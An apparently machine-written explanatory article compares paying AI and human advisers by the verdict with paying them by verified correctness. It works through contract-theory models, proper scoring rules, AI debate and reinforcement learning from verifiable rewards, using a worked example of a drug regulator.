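# Paying AI advisers by the verdict or by verified correctness

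## What does it mean to pay an adviser by the verdict or by verified correctness?

A decision-maker who relies on advisers has to choose what to reward them for. An adviser, which can be a person or an AI system, gathers evidence that the decision-maker lacks the time or skill to gather, and reports back. This work takes effort that the decision-maker mostly cannot see, and so cannot reward directly. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the principal (here the decision-maker) wants effort from an agent (the adviser) but sees only the results.

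Under *verdict pay*, an adviser's reward depends on which side the decision-maker adopts. A lawyer who takes a share of the damages is one example. Under *accuracy pay*, the reward depends on how well the adviser's report matches the truth, which someone establishes independently of the verdict. A forecaster might, for instance, earn a bonus based on the accuracy of past forecasts. The two schemes often reward the same adviser, because a competent decision-maker tends to side with the adviser who is right. They reward different advisers when the decision-maker errs or when the available evidence points away from the truth.

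A third option is to pay for the evidence itself, but Tirole (1993) explains in *The Internal Organization of Government* that this is often impractical because information is hard to describe in a contract before anyone has found it. A plaintiff therefore pays a lawyer based on whether the case succeeds and how large the award is, not on the quality of the argument. Tirole admits to overstating the point, since colleagues do remember who made a good case. Still, paying by the verdict is very convenient because the decision-maker needs to observe only the decision.

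### What an AI system earns and what it spends

For an AI system, "pay" mainly means the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores each one, and an optimizer adjusts the model based on the scores. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes how this makes rewarded answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Saying that a payment makes a model search harder means that training with that reward makes the model search more often, and doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

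Pay can also be a payoff stated in a model's instructions, which works only if the model acts on it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats this responsiveness as something to measure rather than assume. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured it in a game where a model could either keep a small reward or give it up and pay a fee to uncover a safety fact that another agent needed. Malenfant varied the fee and the model's share of the team's reward over 3,015 decisions per model. A self-interested player would switch to uncovering the fact when its share reached 0.35 plus the fee. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to that point, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Muse Spark 1.1 uncovered the fact more often when its share was higher, but never less than half the time. Fable 5 paid to uncover the fact in 97.9%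 of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it identified the better-paying option every time. Contract theory therefore predicts some models well from stated payoffs and others badly.

What an AI adviser spends is computation. Checking a claim uses up tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), time and hardware, and calls to search engines or other tools add to the bill. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, put this into a formula. An AI agent privately picks a language model and a token budget x, and the quality of its output is

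q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

which climbs at first and then flattens toward a ceiling M, at a speed that k sets. The client sees only q and hands over a share α of its value. If a token costs c, the agent spends nothing until α exceeds c/(Mk), and beyond that point its budget grows only with the logarithm of the share. Pay below the threshold buys no effort at all.

Whether the model itself bears that cost is less clear. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) assumes that an AI agent maximizes the user's payment minus its own cost of doing the task, because providers face this trade-off and their agents may learn it in training. During training, though, a longer search doesn't reduce the model's reward unless the reward function penalizes it, and the model has no other reason to search less unless a length limit forces a choice. Training on checked answers tends to produce longer reasoning before the answer,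 according to *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025).

### Scoring a stated probability

Paying an adviser for accuracy requires a formula that turns a report and an outcome into a reward. Suppose the adviser reports a probability r that a claim is true. The obvious formula, which pays r if the claim is true and 1 − r if it is false, rewards overstatement. An adviser who believes the claim with probability 0.6 expects 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r), or 0.4 + 0.2r, and does best by reporting r = 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that this linear score, despite its intuitive appeal, has the same defect for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature.

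A scoring rule is *proper* if stating one's true belief maximizes the expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other report does equally well. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Glenn Brier was looking in 1950 for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and found the quadratic rule. John McCarthy stated the general property in 1956. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open now scores its entrants with Brier's rule, and another site, Metaculus, uses the logarithmic rule.

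Written as a reward, the quadratic score is 1 − (r − outcome)². To see that it is strictly proper, let q be the adviser's true belief and r the report. The claim is true with probability q, so the expected score is

q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²]

= 1 − q + 2qr − r²

= 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

Only the term (r − q)² depends on the report r. It is zero when r equals the adviser's belief q and positive otherwise, so the adviser does best only by reporting honestly. An adviser who misstates a belief by 0.1 loses 0.01 on average, and one who misstates it by 0.3 loses 0.09. The term q(1 − q) is what the adviser loses on average by being unsure. It shrinks as the belief moves toward 0 or 1, so accuracy pay can also reward finding things out.

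The logarithmic score pays log r if the claim is true and log(1 − r) if it is false. Its expected value, q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r), has slope q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = q, so this rule is also strictly proper. An adviser who gives a probability of 0 to a claim that turns out to be true receives minus infinity, whereas the quadratic score always stays between 0 and 1. The *stake* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Multiplying a proper rule by a positive constant leaves it proper, so a decision-maker can raise a quadratic stake from 1 to 100 without giving the adviser a reason to misreport.

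A decision-maker loses nothing by using only proper scoring rules, as *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains. Any rule can be converted into a proper one. For each belief, the new rule pays an honest report exactly what the adviser's preferred report would have earned under the old rule. The adviser's income in every outcome and incentive to look for information stay the same, but honesty is now optimal. Among proper rules, the quadratic one does not necessarily motivate the most searching.

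Paying by verified correctness requires someone to learn the outcome. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), on getting AI systems to report what they know, points out that a proper scoring rule takes the true outcome as an input. Paying by the verdict doesn't require this, which is the main reason AI researchers took an interest in it.

### Debate, consultancy and verifiable rewards

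*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through *debate*, in which two models argue over a question in short turns until a judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each model tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

In *consultancy*, one model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time.

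In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, a program checks each answer, and the model earns a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of how to train an open language model.

Debaters and consultants are rewarded by the verdict, while models trained with verifiable rewards are rewarded for verified correctness. The case for debate rests on the claim, central to Irving and colleagues' proposal, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Where this holds, the honest debater has the winning strategy, and rewarding the verdict produces accurate answers even though nobody knew the truth beforehand. Irving and colleagues consider whether it holds in any given setting an empirical question.

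In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same mathematics problems with each kind of reward. In the debate version, one player, Alice, writes a solution, another player, Bob, criticizes it, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. This is a *constant-sum* reward, meaning that any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. The comparison version has no Bob. It uses a reference answer, which the debate rewards do not, and gives Alice 1 if her final answer matches it and 0 if it doesn't.

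A right-or-wrong check like this is a coarse kind of accuracy pay. It resembles what Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score, which pays forecasters when the outcome they ranked most likely happens. That score is proper but not strictly proper. A model does best to give an answer whether it is 51% or 99% sure of it, and it gains nothing by revealing how sure it is.

Both payments appear side by side in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, where people debated questions about short stories that the judge had not read. The judge's score was the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability the judge finally put on the correct answer, less 0.05 for each extra round. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge put on that debater's own answer. The formula is nearly the same, but the judge answers to the truth and the debaters answer to the judge. Say the judge ends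 at 90% for answer A, and B is correct. Leaving the deduction for rounds aside, the judge scores −3.32 and so does the debater who defended B. The debater who defended the false answer scores −0.15, close to the maximum of zero. (No money hung on any of this for the judges, who earned an hourly wage and competed for places on a leaderboard.)

### A drug with an uncertain benefit and an uncertain harm

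Suppose a health regulator must decide whether to expand the use of an existing drug, leave it unchanged, or restrict it. The drug may have an extra benefit and it may have a hidden harm, each with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The regulator cannot investigate, but two advisers can, one looking for the benefit and the other for the harm. This example follows Tirole's model, which has two causes, a status quo, and a search that may fail. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) developed that model into a case for giving each cause its own advocate.

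One search costs 1. The fact is true with probability 1/2, and a search proves a true fact half the time and never proves a false one, so a search succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. It fails with probability 3/4, which includes a 1/4 probability that the fact is true but the search missed it. After a failed search, the probability that the fact is true therefore drops from 1/2 to (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3.

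A proof here is *hard evidence*, meaning an adviser can hide it but cannot forge it. Michael and colleagues built something similar into their debates. The debaters chose which quotations from the story to show, and the software marked verbatim quotations so the judge could trust them.

Proof of the benefit alone leads the regulator to expand, and proof of the harm alone to restrict. With both proofs or neither, the regulator keeps the drug's use as it is. If both advisers search and hand over whatever they find, the possibilities are these:

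| What the regulator sees | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of benefit only | 3/16 | Expand |
| Proof of harm only | 3/16 | Restrict |
| Proof of both | 1/16 | Keep |
| No proof | 9/16 | Keep |

Suppose the first row comes up, so one adviser has proved the benefit and the other has searched for the harm and failed. The regulator expands the drug's use, though the chance of a hidden harm is still 1/3. Under verdict pay, the benefit adviser is paid and the harm adviser gets nothing, whatever happens to patients later. Under accuracy pay, with a quadratic score of stake 1, a harm adviser who honestly states 1/3 earns 8/9 if the drug proves harmless and 5/9 if the harm emerges, for an average of 7/9. The adviser would average 2/3 by claiming that there is certainly no harm, and 3/4 by repeating the original 1/2.

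The example gives three tests for a payment. The first is whether it makes an adviser spend 1 on an inquiry that fails three times out of four, and how large a stake that takes. The second is whether it discourages *withholding*, which means finding a relevant fact and not reporting it. A regulator who receives no proof cannot tell whether the adviser never searched, searched and found nothing, or found something and kept it quiet. The third is whether it preserves the advisers' opposed interests. Under verdict pay, one adviser gains when the regulator expands and the other when the regulator restricts, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. When the truth sets both rewards, that reason may weaken or disappear, and the regulator may lose a check that cost nothing extra.

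## Does paying by the verdict make advisers search harder for evidence?

Paying advisers by the verdict can make them search thoroughly, but Dewatripont and Tirole argue that it does so cheaply only if each adviser speaks for one side. They assume that a contract can tie pay only to the decision, so the regulator can set just one payment for each of its three options. The regulator also cannot fine an adviser, so no payment can be negative.

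The weak point is that the regulator keeps the drug's use as it is whether it has both proofs or neither. An adviser who worked hard and proved both facts therefore earns the same as an idle one.

### One adviser for both sides

Suppose a single adviser handles both questions and receives w if the regulator expands or restricts, and nothing if it keeps. Paying for "keep" would only make not searching more attractive. A search costs K and succeeds with probability x. In the drug example, K is 1 and x is 1/4. Tirole assumes at this stage that the adviser hands over whatever it finds.

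An adviser who looks only for the benefit expects xw − K. One who looks for both facts gets paid if exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x), and so expects 2x(1 − x)w − 2K. The second search is worth making if

2x(1 − x)w − 2K ≥ xw − K,

which simplifies to

w ≥ K/[x(1 − 2x)].

With the drug's numbers, w must be at least 8 for the second search to be worthwhile. That search succeeds one time in four. Success earns the adviser w if the first search failed, which happens three times in four, but loses the adviser w if the first search succeeded, because the new proof cancels the old one. The second search therefore adds 3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8 to the chance of being paid, so w/8 must be at least the search's cost of 1.

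The adviser then collects 8 with probability 6/16, so the regulator expects to pay 3 for effort that costs 2. The extra 1 is *rent*, or pay above the cost of effort. Rent is higher when the adviser is more capable. At x = 0.4, the required payment is 12.5, and the regulator expects to pay 6 for the same effort. Once x reaches 1/2, finding a second proof is at least as likely to lose the adviser the payment as to earn it, and no set of payments tied to the decision will make one adviser search both sides.

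Tirole points out that the regulator can avoid this problem by letting the adviser discard one of two conflicting proofs. Finding a second proof then can't hurt the adviser, and the required payment drops to K/[x(1 − x)], or 5.33. The regulator gets both searches again, but sometimes acts after seeing only one of the two proofs found.

### Two advocates

Now give each question to a different adviser. The benefit adviser earns w if the regulator expands and nothing otherwise, and the harm adviser earns w if it restricts. Assuming the other side is searching too, the benefit adviser wins only by finding its proof while its opponent fails, which has probability x(1 − x). Without a search it wins nothing. It will search if

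w ≥ K/[x(1 − x)],

which in the drug example is 16/3, or about 5.33. Each adviser wins with probability 3/16 and so expects to receive exactly 1, the cost of its search. The regulator pays 2 on average for 2 of effort and leaves no rent.

With two advocates, a proof of the harm still cancels a proof of the benefit, but the loss falls on the other adviser, so the one who found the proof has no reason to regret it. Two advocates also work where a single adviser fails altogether. At x = 1/2, each needs a payment of only 4. Above x = 1/2 the payment rises again, because both advocates often find proof and then neither wins, but it never includes any rent.

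All of this assumes that the decision follows the evidence. The regulator must be willing to expand on the basis of one proof, even though the hidden harm still has a probability of 1/3. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out when that is sensible. In the drug example, the regulator should act on a single proof as long as a mistaken change is less than twice as bad as a mistaken failure to change.

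Tirole assumes that the decision-maker picks the best option given the evidence, and calls the assumption strong. A mildly inattentive regulator does limited damage. If it overlooks one proof in five, the chance that a search produces a proof the regulator notices falls from 0.25 to 0.2, and the pay each advocate needs rises from 5.33 to 6.25. A regulator who can be persuaded without any proof is a more serious problem. Verdict pay rewards whatever moves the verdict, so an advocate will rely on talking instead of searching if talking takes less effort.

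### Splitting a fixed reward

Debates between AI systems, such as those of Irving and colleagues and of Kenton and colleagues, mostly use the constant-sum form of verdict pay. To put the drug example in this form, let S be the stake. The winner takes S, the loser takes nothing, and if the regulator keeps the drug's current use each adviser gets half. (A debate judge usually has to name a winner, but a judge who flips a coin when the evidence balances gives each side the same half on average.)

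Finding a proof raises the benefit adviser's reward by S/2, whether or not the harm adviser has also found one. If the harm adviser has a proof, the benefit adviser's proof turns a loss into a draw and raises the reward from 0 to S/2. If the harm adviser has found nothing, it turns a draw into a win and raises the reward from S/2 to S. A search that succeeds with probability x therefore adds xS/2 to the adviser's expected reward whatever the opponent does, and the adviser searches if S is at least 2K/x, which is 8 here. Under the winner-only contract, by contrast, a proof is worth 5.33 to an adviser whose opponent failed and nothing to one whose opponent succeeded.

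This steadiness is expensive if the advisers are people. The regulator now pays out 8 every time, so each adviser expects 4 in return for 1 of effort, a rent of 3. When the adviser is a model in training, the developer pays for the computation but not for the reward, so the rent costs nothing. This last step is an inference from how training works, not a result of contract theory. If it is right, the main economic objection to constant-sum rewards does not apply to AI debate.

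### When findings arrive one at a time

The models so far let each adviser search once, without knowing how the other is doing. Beniers and colleagues split the available time into two periods and let proofs become public before the time is up. In the drug example, the probability that a fact exists after one failed search for it is 1/3, so a second search succeeds with probability 1/6.

Suppose the benefit adviser finds its proof in the first period and everyone sees it. The harm adviser can no longer win, because finding its own proof would at best bring the regulator back to "keep", which pays nothing under the winner-only contract. So it stops looking just when the regulator is about to expand the drug's use and most needs to know about the harm.

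To prevent this, the regulator has to pay for "keep". The payment must be 6, which is K divided by the chance of success in the second period. But an adviser can then collect 6 by doing nothing while the other side fails, so a win has to pay more. Beniers and colleagues find that the cheapest sufficient amount is twice as much, or 12. A loss still pays nothing. These are the payments of a constant-sum reward with a stake of 12, so the form that AI researchers took from games is also the cheapest contract, within this model, that keeps both sides searching after one of them has fallen behind. It still leaves each adviser a large rent of 4.25, because each expects to receive 6 and spends 1.75 on average (1 in the first period, and another 1 in the three cases out of four where the first search failed).

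Beniers and colleagues show that if the regulator waits until one adviser has found something before offering the trailing adviser a new contract, both advisers put off searching until the second period. The regulator would have to bring in a third adviser at that point.

Having both sides wait until the end to reveal anything works better. Neither then knows whether it has fallen behind, and a payment of 9.6 for a win alone is enough. The rent falls from 4.25 to 0.5. Some rent remains because the payment has to be high enough to motivate the less promising second search, so it overpays an adviser who succeeds on the first.

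The regulator can also make the advisers take turns. Beniers and colleagues use the example of government budgets, where a spending ministry makes its case first and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut. Suppose the benefit adviser searches in the first period for a prize of 5.33. If it finds a proof, the regulator offers the harm adviser 4 for bringing the decision back to "keep". If it finds none, the regulator offers 4 for "restrict". The harm adviser now earns 4 for a proof in either case and its work can no longer be cancelled, so neither adviser keeps any rent. However, each fact gets one search instead of two. Giving each adviser two periods in turn restores the full search and leaves a rent of only 0.5 each, but the decision takes twice as long.

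Rents cost nothing in training, so saving on them matters less than the problem that made those savings necessary. An adviser that sees it cannot win still needs a reward to search for evidence, or the search becomes one-sided halfway through.

### If the decision-maker can pay for evidence

Advocates solve a problem that exists only because the regulator cannot pay for findings. If it can, Tirole notes, a single adviser who receives K/x for each proof does just as well. In the drug example that is 4 per proof. A second proof now adds 4 to the adviser's pay instead of wiping out the first 4, so the adviser has no reason to hold back on either side. The regulator again expects to pay 2 for 2 of effort. With one search per fact, the arrangements compare as follows:

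| Arrangement | Smallest payment that works | Expected total pay | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, paid if the decision changes | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Two advocates, each paid only for a win | 5.33 | 2 | 0 |
| Two advocates, fixed total | 8 for a win, 4 for "keep" | 8 | 6 |
| One adviser, paid per proof | 4 per proof | 2 | 0 |

This weakens the case for advocates only to the extent that someone can recognize a relevant finding and write a rule that rewards it. That is hard with a lawyer but may sometimes be easier with an AI adviser, because a developer can log every search and a program can check some results, such as whether code crashes on a given input. Where such checks exist, the argument from search effort gives no reason to prefer two opposed models to one model rewarded for each confirmed finding. It still applies where only the judge can assess whether the evidence, such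 as a passage in a document or a step in an argument, is relevant.

Advocacy might still be cheaper for other reasons. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, extended Dewatripont and Tirole's line of work to contracts that depend on the information an adviser provides as well as on the decision. Under these contracts, Kim finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially under advocacy, and that the decision-maker prefers partisan advocates to the other arrangements. A natural explanation is that someone who already wants a side to win needs less pay to work for it. It is hard to see an equivalent to this saving on wages in a model motivated only by the reward.

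### How people behave under these payments

Hoppe and Kusterer (2011), in *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard*, tested whether people are as reluctant to work against themselves as the theory predicts. In their sales task, each merchant had two products and employed either one sales representative for both or one for each. Promoting a product cost a representative 2 euros. It raised that product's chance of selling by 50 percentage points from a base of 40%, and in the version with conflict it lowered the other product's chance by 30 points. The merchant received 15 euros for each sale and could base wages only on what had sold.

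*Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents* (Kusterer, 2014) reports an experiment in which 474 University of Cologne students played a single round for money. When the products conflicted, both were promoted in 36.7% of cases if one representative handled them and in 75% if there were two representatives. The conflict, rather than the workload, seems to be the cause, because a lone representative promoted both products 87.7% of the time when they didn't conflict.

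| | Both products promoted | Merchant's average profit (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, one representative | 36.7% | 7.50 |
| Conflict, two representatives | 75% | 7.20 |
| No conflict, one representative | 87.7% | 14.30 |
| No conflict, two representatives | 70% | 10.70 |

Splitting the work doubled the rate of full effort but did not significantly change the merchant's profit (7.50 and 7.20 euros, p = 0.713). The theory had predicted a fairly small advantage for two representatives, 13.83 euros against 12.16, so a test of this size might easily have missed it. The gap also narrowed because merchants with two representatives paid out more in total, 8.60 euros on average against 7.20, and because many lone representatives worked harder than their wages justified. Kusterer looks at 46 offers that gave the representative a decent share of the proceeds. In 45 of them a purely selfish representative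 would have promoted nothing, yet 18 promoted both products and 21 promoted one. Kusterer interprets this as people repaying a generous offer.

The experiment supports the claim that a person doing two tasks puts in less effort when one undermines the other. It is weaker evidence about advice, because nobody searched for facts or tried to convince anyone, and the conflict between the tasks came from a number in the instructions rather than from two findings cancelling out. Goodwill also may not predict how AI systems behave, since the models Malenfant tested differed widely in how closely they followed their stated payoffs.

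*Information gatekeepers* (Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, 2012) studies a game closer to the adviser's job. Two adversaries can pay for public information about an unknown fact to sway a decision-maker. Because the information is public, it can hurt the side that bought it. Each adversary therefore has to judge whether the current evidence is good enough to stop or bad enough to justify buying more.

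In *Information Gatekeepers*, the subjects stayed close to the predicted strategies over 40 matches and showed little sign of learning. Mistakes occurred 15% of the time, and buying too much (39%) was far more common than buying too little (8%). People in opposed roles thus search at least as much as theory predicts, which is encouraging for verdict pay. However, the reported comparisons concern the two adversaries' costs, not whether an impartial adviser would have searched less.

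### Unequal stakes

Those cost comparisons point to a weakness, which is that the evidence may become lopsided even if the total amount does not fall. When information becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary buys less and the other buys more, both in theory and in laboratory experiments.

The same thing happens in the drug example if the prizes differ. Suppose the benefit adviser earns 6 for a win and the harm adviser only 4. With no opponent, the harm adviser would just be willing to search, since a 1/4 chance of 4 covers the cost of 1. Against an opponent who searches, its chance of winning falls to 3/16, so a search is worth only 0.75 and it doesn't search. The regulator may then hear about the benefit but never about the harm. A constant-sum reward gives both sides the same stake, but one side may still be less likely to find evidence. With S = 8, an adviser whose search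 succeeds one time in eight rather than one in four gains only 0.5 from searching, which is less than the cost of 1, so it also stays idle. Two copies of one model could end up in this position if evidence is much harder to find for one answer than for the other.

Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach (2019), in *Searching for evidence*, study this problem in merger control. A firm wants a judge to approve its merger, and a competition authority wants the judge to block it. The case has three separate aspects, and each may have evidence for the merger, against it, both or neither. The firm stands to gain so much that it always investigates all three. The authority's staff gain little from a win beyond better career prospects, and if that gain is small enough, they investigate nothing.

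As a remedy, Gössl and colleagues propose admitting evidence on only two of the three aspects. This reduces the firm's advantage, which can make it worthwhile for the authority to fight the case. The judge then learns nothing about the third aspect but hears both sides on the other two, which can improve her decisions.

Investigating more aspects does not always improve decisions. An earlier version of the model in Kusterer's thesis compares the cost of wrong decisions when both sides fully investigate two aspects with the cost when only the firm investigates all three. The cost is lower with both sides investigating if the probability that a given piece of evidence exists is between about 0.27 and 0.73, except at exactly one half, where the two costs are equal. If evidence is rarer or more common than that, the cost is lower when only the firm investigates.

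## Does paying for verified correctness make advisers search harder?

Accuracy pay can make an adviser search harder than verdict pay does, but this depends heavily on the scoring rule. A proper scoring rule gives an adviser a reason to report its belief honestly, but not necessarily a reason to investigate first. In the drug example, an adviser who never investigates can truthfully report a probability of 1/2 and still receive 3/4 of the stake under the quadratic score.

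The motive to search comes from the amount by which the adviser expects a search to raise its score.

### What a search adds to the score

Let G(q) be the score that an honest adviser expects when its belief is q. An adviser that doesn't search keeps its prior belief p and expects G(p). Searching will change the belief in a way the adviser can't predict, so an adviser that searches expects the average of G over the possible new beliefs. In *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022), the adviser searches if this average, minus the cost of searching, is at least G(p).

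The possible beliefs after a search average out to the belief before it, so if G were a straight line, searching would not raise the average score. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, describe the gain from searching as a measure of how sharply G curves around the prior. G never curves downward under a proper rule, so a search cannot lower the expected score, but the gain can be tiny.

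For the quadratic score, G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q). A search in the drug example proves the fact with probability 1/4, which brings the belief to 1 and the expected score to 1. It fails with probability 3/4, which brings the belief to 1/3 and the expected score to 7/9. On average the adviser expects

(1/4)(1) + (3/4)(7/9) = 5/6,

compared with 3/4 if it doesn't search. The search adds 1/12 of the stake. Since it costs 1, the stake must be at least 12.

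The *two-sided bet* is a cruder rule. The adviser says whether the fact is more or less likely than the prior, and earns the full stake if it is on the right side and nothing otherwise. With a prior of 1/2, G(q) is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is V-shaped with its point at 1/2. The adviser now expects

(1/4)(1) + (3/4)(2/3) = 3/4

with a search and 1/2 without one. The gain is 1/4, so a stake of 4 is enough. This has a simple explanation. An adviser without a proof can do no better than bet that the fact is false. A proof turns a bet it would have lost into one it wins, and a search finds a proof one time in four.

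The two forms of verdict pay for opposed advocates fall between these scoring rules:

| Payment | What a search adds, as a share of the stake | Smallest stake that works |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided bet on the fact | 1/4 | 4 |
| Verdict pay for a win only, against an opponent who searches | 3/16 | 5.33 |
| Verdict pay, constant-sum | 1/8 | 8 |
| Quadratic score on the fact | 1/12 | 12 |

So neither payment is better in general. Paying by the truth instead of the verdict lowers the stake if the decision-maker uses the bet and raises it if they use the best-known scoring rule.

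For a model in training, whose rewards cost nothing, the size of the stake probably matters less than how the gain from searching compares with any penalty for long searches and with the random variation in the score. The bet pays all or nothing, whereas the quadratic score gives an adviser who never searches exactly 3/4 every time. Still, a search adds about half a standard deviation to the score under both rules. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a result from a training experiment.

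### Why the bet works best for a single fact

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, looked for the proper rule that makes a search most valuable when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. Without such a limit there would be no best rule, since doubling all payments doubles the gain. For a single quantity, the best rule is always a two-sided bet with the point of the V at the prior. The decision-maker needs to know the prior to set it up, but not how informative the search will be.

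When the prior is not 1/2, the two sides of the bet must pay different amounts. Suppose the hidden harm has a prior probability of 0.2, and a search raises it to 0.4 a third of the time and lowers it to 0.1 otherwise. An even-money bet gives the adviser no reason to search, because the adviser would bet on "no harm" whatever it found. The best rule pays the full stake for a bet on "harm" if the harm is present, and a quarter of the stake for a bet on "no harm" if it is absent. An adviser that has not searched then expects 0.2 of the stake from either side, and searching adds 1/12 of the stake. Under the quadratic score, searching adds only 0.02 of the stake. To cover a search that costs 1, the stake must therefore be at least 12 with the bet and 50 with the quadratic score.

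Under the right-or-wrong grading in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, as with the even-money bet, a model gains from further checking only to the extent that the checking might change its answer.

The quadratic score does worst when evidence is weak. Li and colleagues show that a search that adds c to the expected score under the best rule may add as little as c² under the quadratic one. A search that moves a belief from 0.5 to either 0.51 or 0.49 adds 0.01 under the bet and 0.0001 under the quadratic score, so the quadratic stake would have to be 100 times as large to give the same incentive. Li and colleagues began this work because standard scoring rules had failed in practice in peer grading, where students predict the marks course staff will give another student's work.

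The quadratic score has an advantage if the decision-maker doesn't know the prior. Li and colleagues prove that no single rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32 times what the quadratic score guarantees. That factor is large, but it holds however weak the evidence is. But a rough estimate of the prior is often good enough for the bet. If the estimate is off by 0.01, the gain from searching falls by at most 0.03.

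A more serious drawback of the bet is that it reveals little about how likely the adviser thinks the harm is. An adviser who believes the harm has probability 1/3 earns the same by reporting 0.01, because both numbers are below 1/2. A regulator about to expand the drug's use would want to know which number the adviser believes. Li and colleagues suggest blending in a small amount of a strictly proper rule. In the drug example, if the score is nine parts bet and one part quadratic, the adviser does best only by reporting their exact belief, and the smallest stake rises only from 4 to 4.29.

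### When the decision-maker knows less about the search

Chen and Yu look for the rule whose gain is largest in the worst case when the decision-maker has only partial knowledge of what the adviser might learn. Unlike Li and colleagues, they limit only the *expected* score of an honest adviser, which must lie between 0 and 1. This allows the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit.

The change makes the quadratic score look better. In the drug example, a search now adds 1/2 under the bet, 1/3 under the quadratic score and 0.31 under the logarithmic score. But actual payments range from −1 to 1 under the bet and from −3 to 1 under the quadratic score. A decision-maker who cannot fine the adviser should give more weight to the limits Li and colleagues use.

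If the decision-maker knows exactly how informative the search is, the bet is again the best rule. If the decision-maker has only a finite list of possibilities for how informative it is, a computer can find the best rule efficiently, and that rule's G consists of several straight pieces.

The quadratic score is the best rule when the adviser can keep refining its belief in ever smaller steps and the decision-maker knows only a lower limit on the size of each step. The bet gives the adviser no motive to continue once its belief has moved away from the prior, because another small step won't move it back across. The quadratic score curves equally everywhere, so the adviser has a motive to continue at every belief. Chen and Yu prove that no other smooth rule does as well.

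The logarithmic score is best when the adviser collects repeated samples. Say an adviser follows patients one at a time in order to predict whether the next one will suffer a side effect. If the forecast is θ after n patients, one more patient moves it by an amount with variance

θ(1 − θ)/(n + 3)².

Near θ = 0.02, another patient hardly moves the forecast and, under the quadratic score, is worth only about 8% of what it would be worth at θ = 0.5. The logarithmic score curves more sharply toward 0 and 1, in proportion to 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. This exactly offsets the smaller movement, so another patient is worth the same at every forecast. A decision-maker who wants advisers to keep studying rare harms therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

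Other work starts from the precision the decision-maker wants. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers an expert who can flip a biased coin as often as it likes, at a fixed cost per flip, before predicting tomorrow's flip. For each proper rule, it derives an index of how large the expert's error will be when the expert chooses the most profitable number of flips, and it finds the rule with the best index. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (2024) studies an adviser who chooses how precisely to measure a continuous quantity. According to *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, the best rule in that setting pays the whole budget if the report is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise.

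A decision-maker who doesn't know what a search costs can learn a good scoring rule from experience. In *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023), the decision-maker offers a rule, receives a report, sees the truth and pays, and repeats this over many rounds. AI developers are well placed to do this because they can run the same model on thousands of questions with known answers.

### Advisers who dislike risk

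The results so far assume that the adviser cares only about its average score. If the adviser instead prefers a safe payment to a risky one, as people often do, the quadratic score doesn't even guarantee honesty. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* gives the example of an analyst who believes a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and faces a quadratic score with a stake of 100. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, while a report of 0.5 pays 75 either way. The honest report pays 81.25 on average, but a sufficiently cautious analyst will choose the certain 75.

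If the decision-maker knows how much the adviser dislikes risk, the best rule for motivating a search still has its point at the prior, with adjusted payments. If the decision-maker doesn't know, the only rules that keep every adviser honest are essentially those that ignore the report and those that pay a fixed prize for naming the more likely outcome. With a prior of 1/2, that prize is the same as the two-sided bet, so in the drug example the bet encourages honesty as well as effort.

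Risk aversion can make an adviser more or less willing to search, depending on how strong it is. With a stake of 1, a risk-neutral adviser will search at a cost of up to 0.25. This limit rises to about 0.263 for a moderately cautious adviser, then falls toward zero as caution increases further. The paper's example is a project forecast, but the same numbers apply to the drug because in both cases a search raises the chance of winning the bet from 1/2 to 3/4.

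These results apply mainly to people. Reinforcement learning normally adjusts a model to increase its average reward, so a model in training has no obvious reason to accept a lower average in exchange for less risk. It might still act cautiously when a stake is only described in its instructions.

### Scoring the facts or the decision

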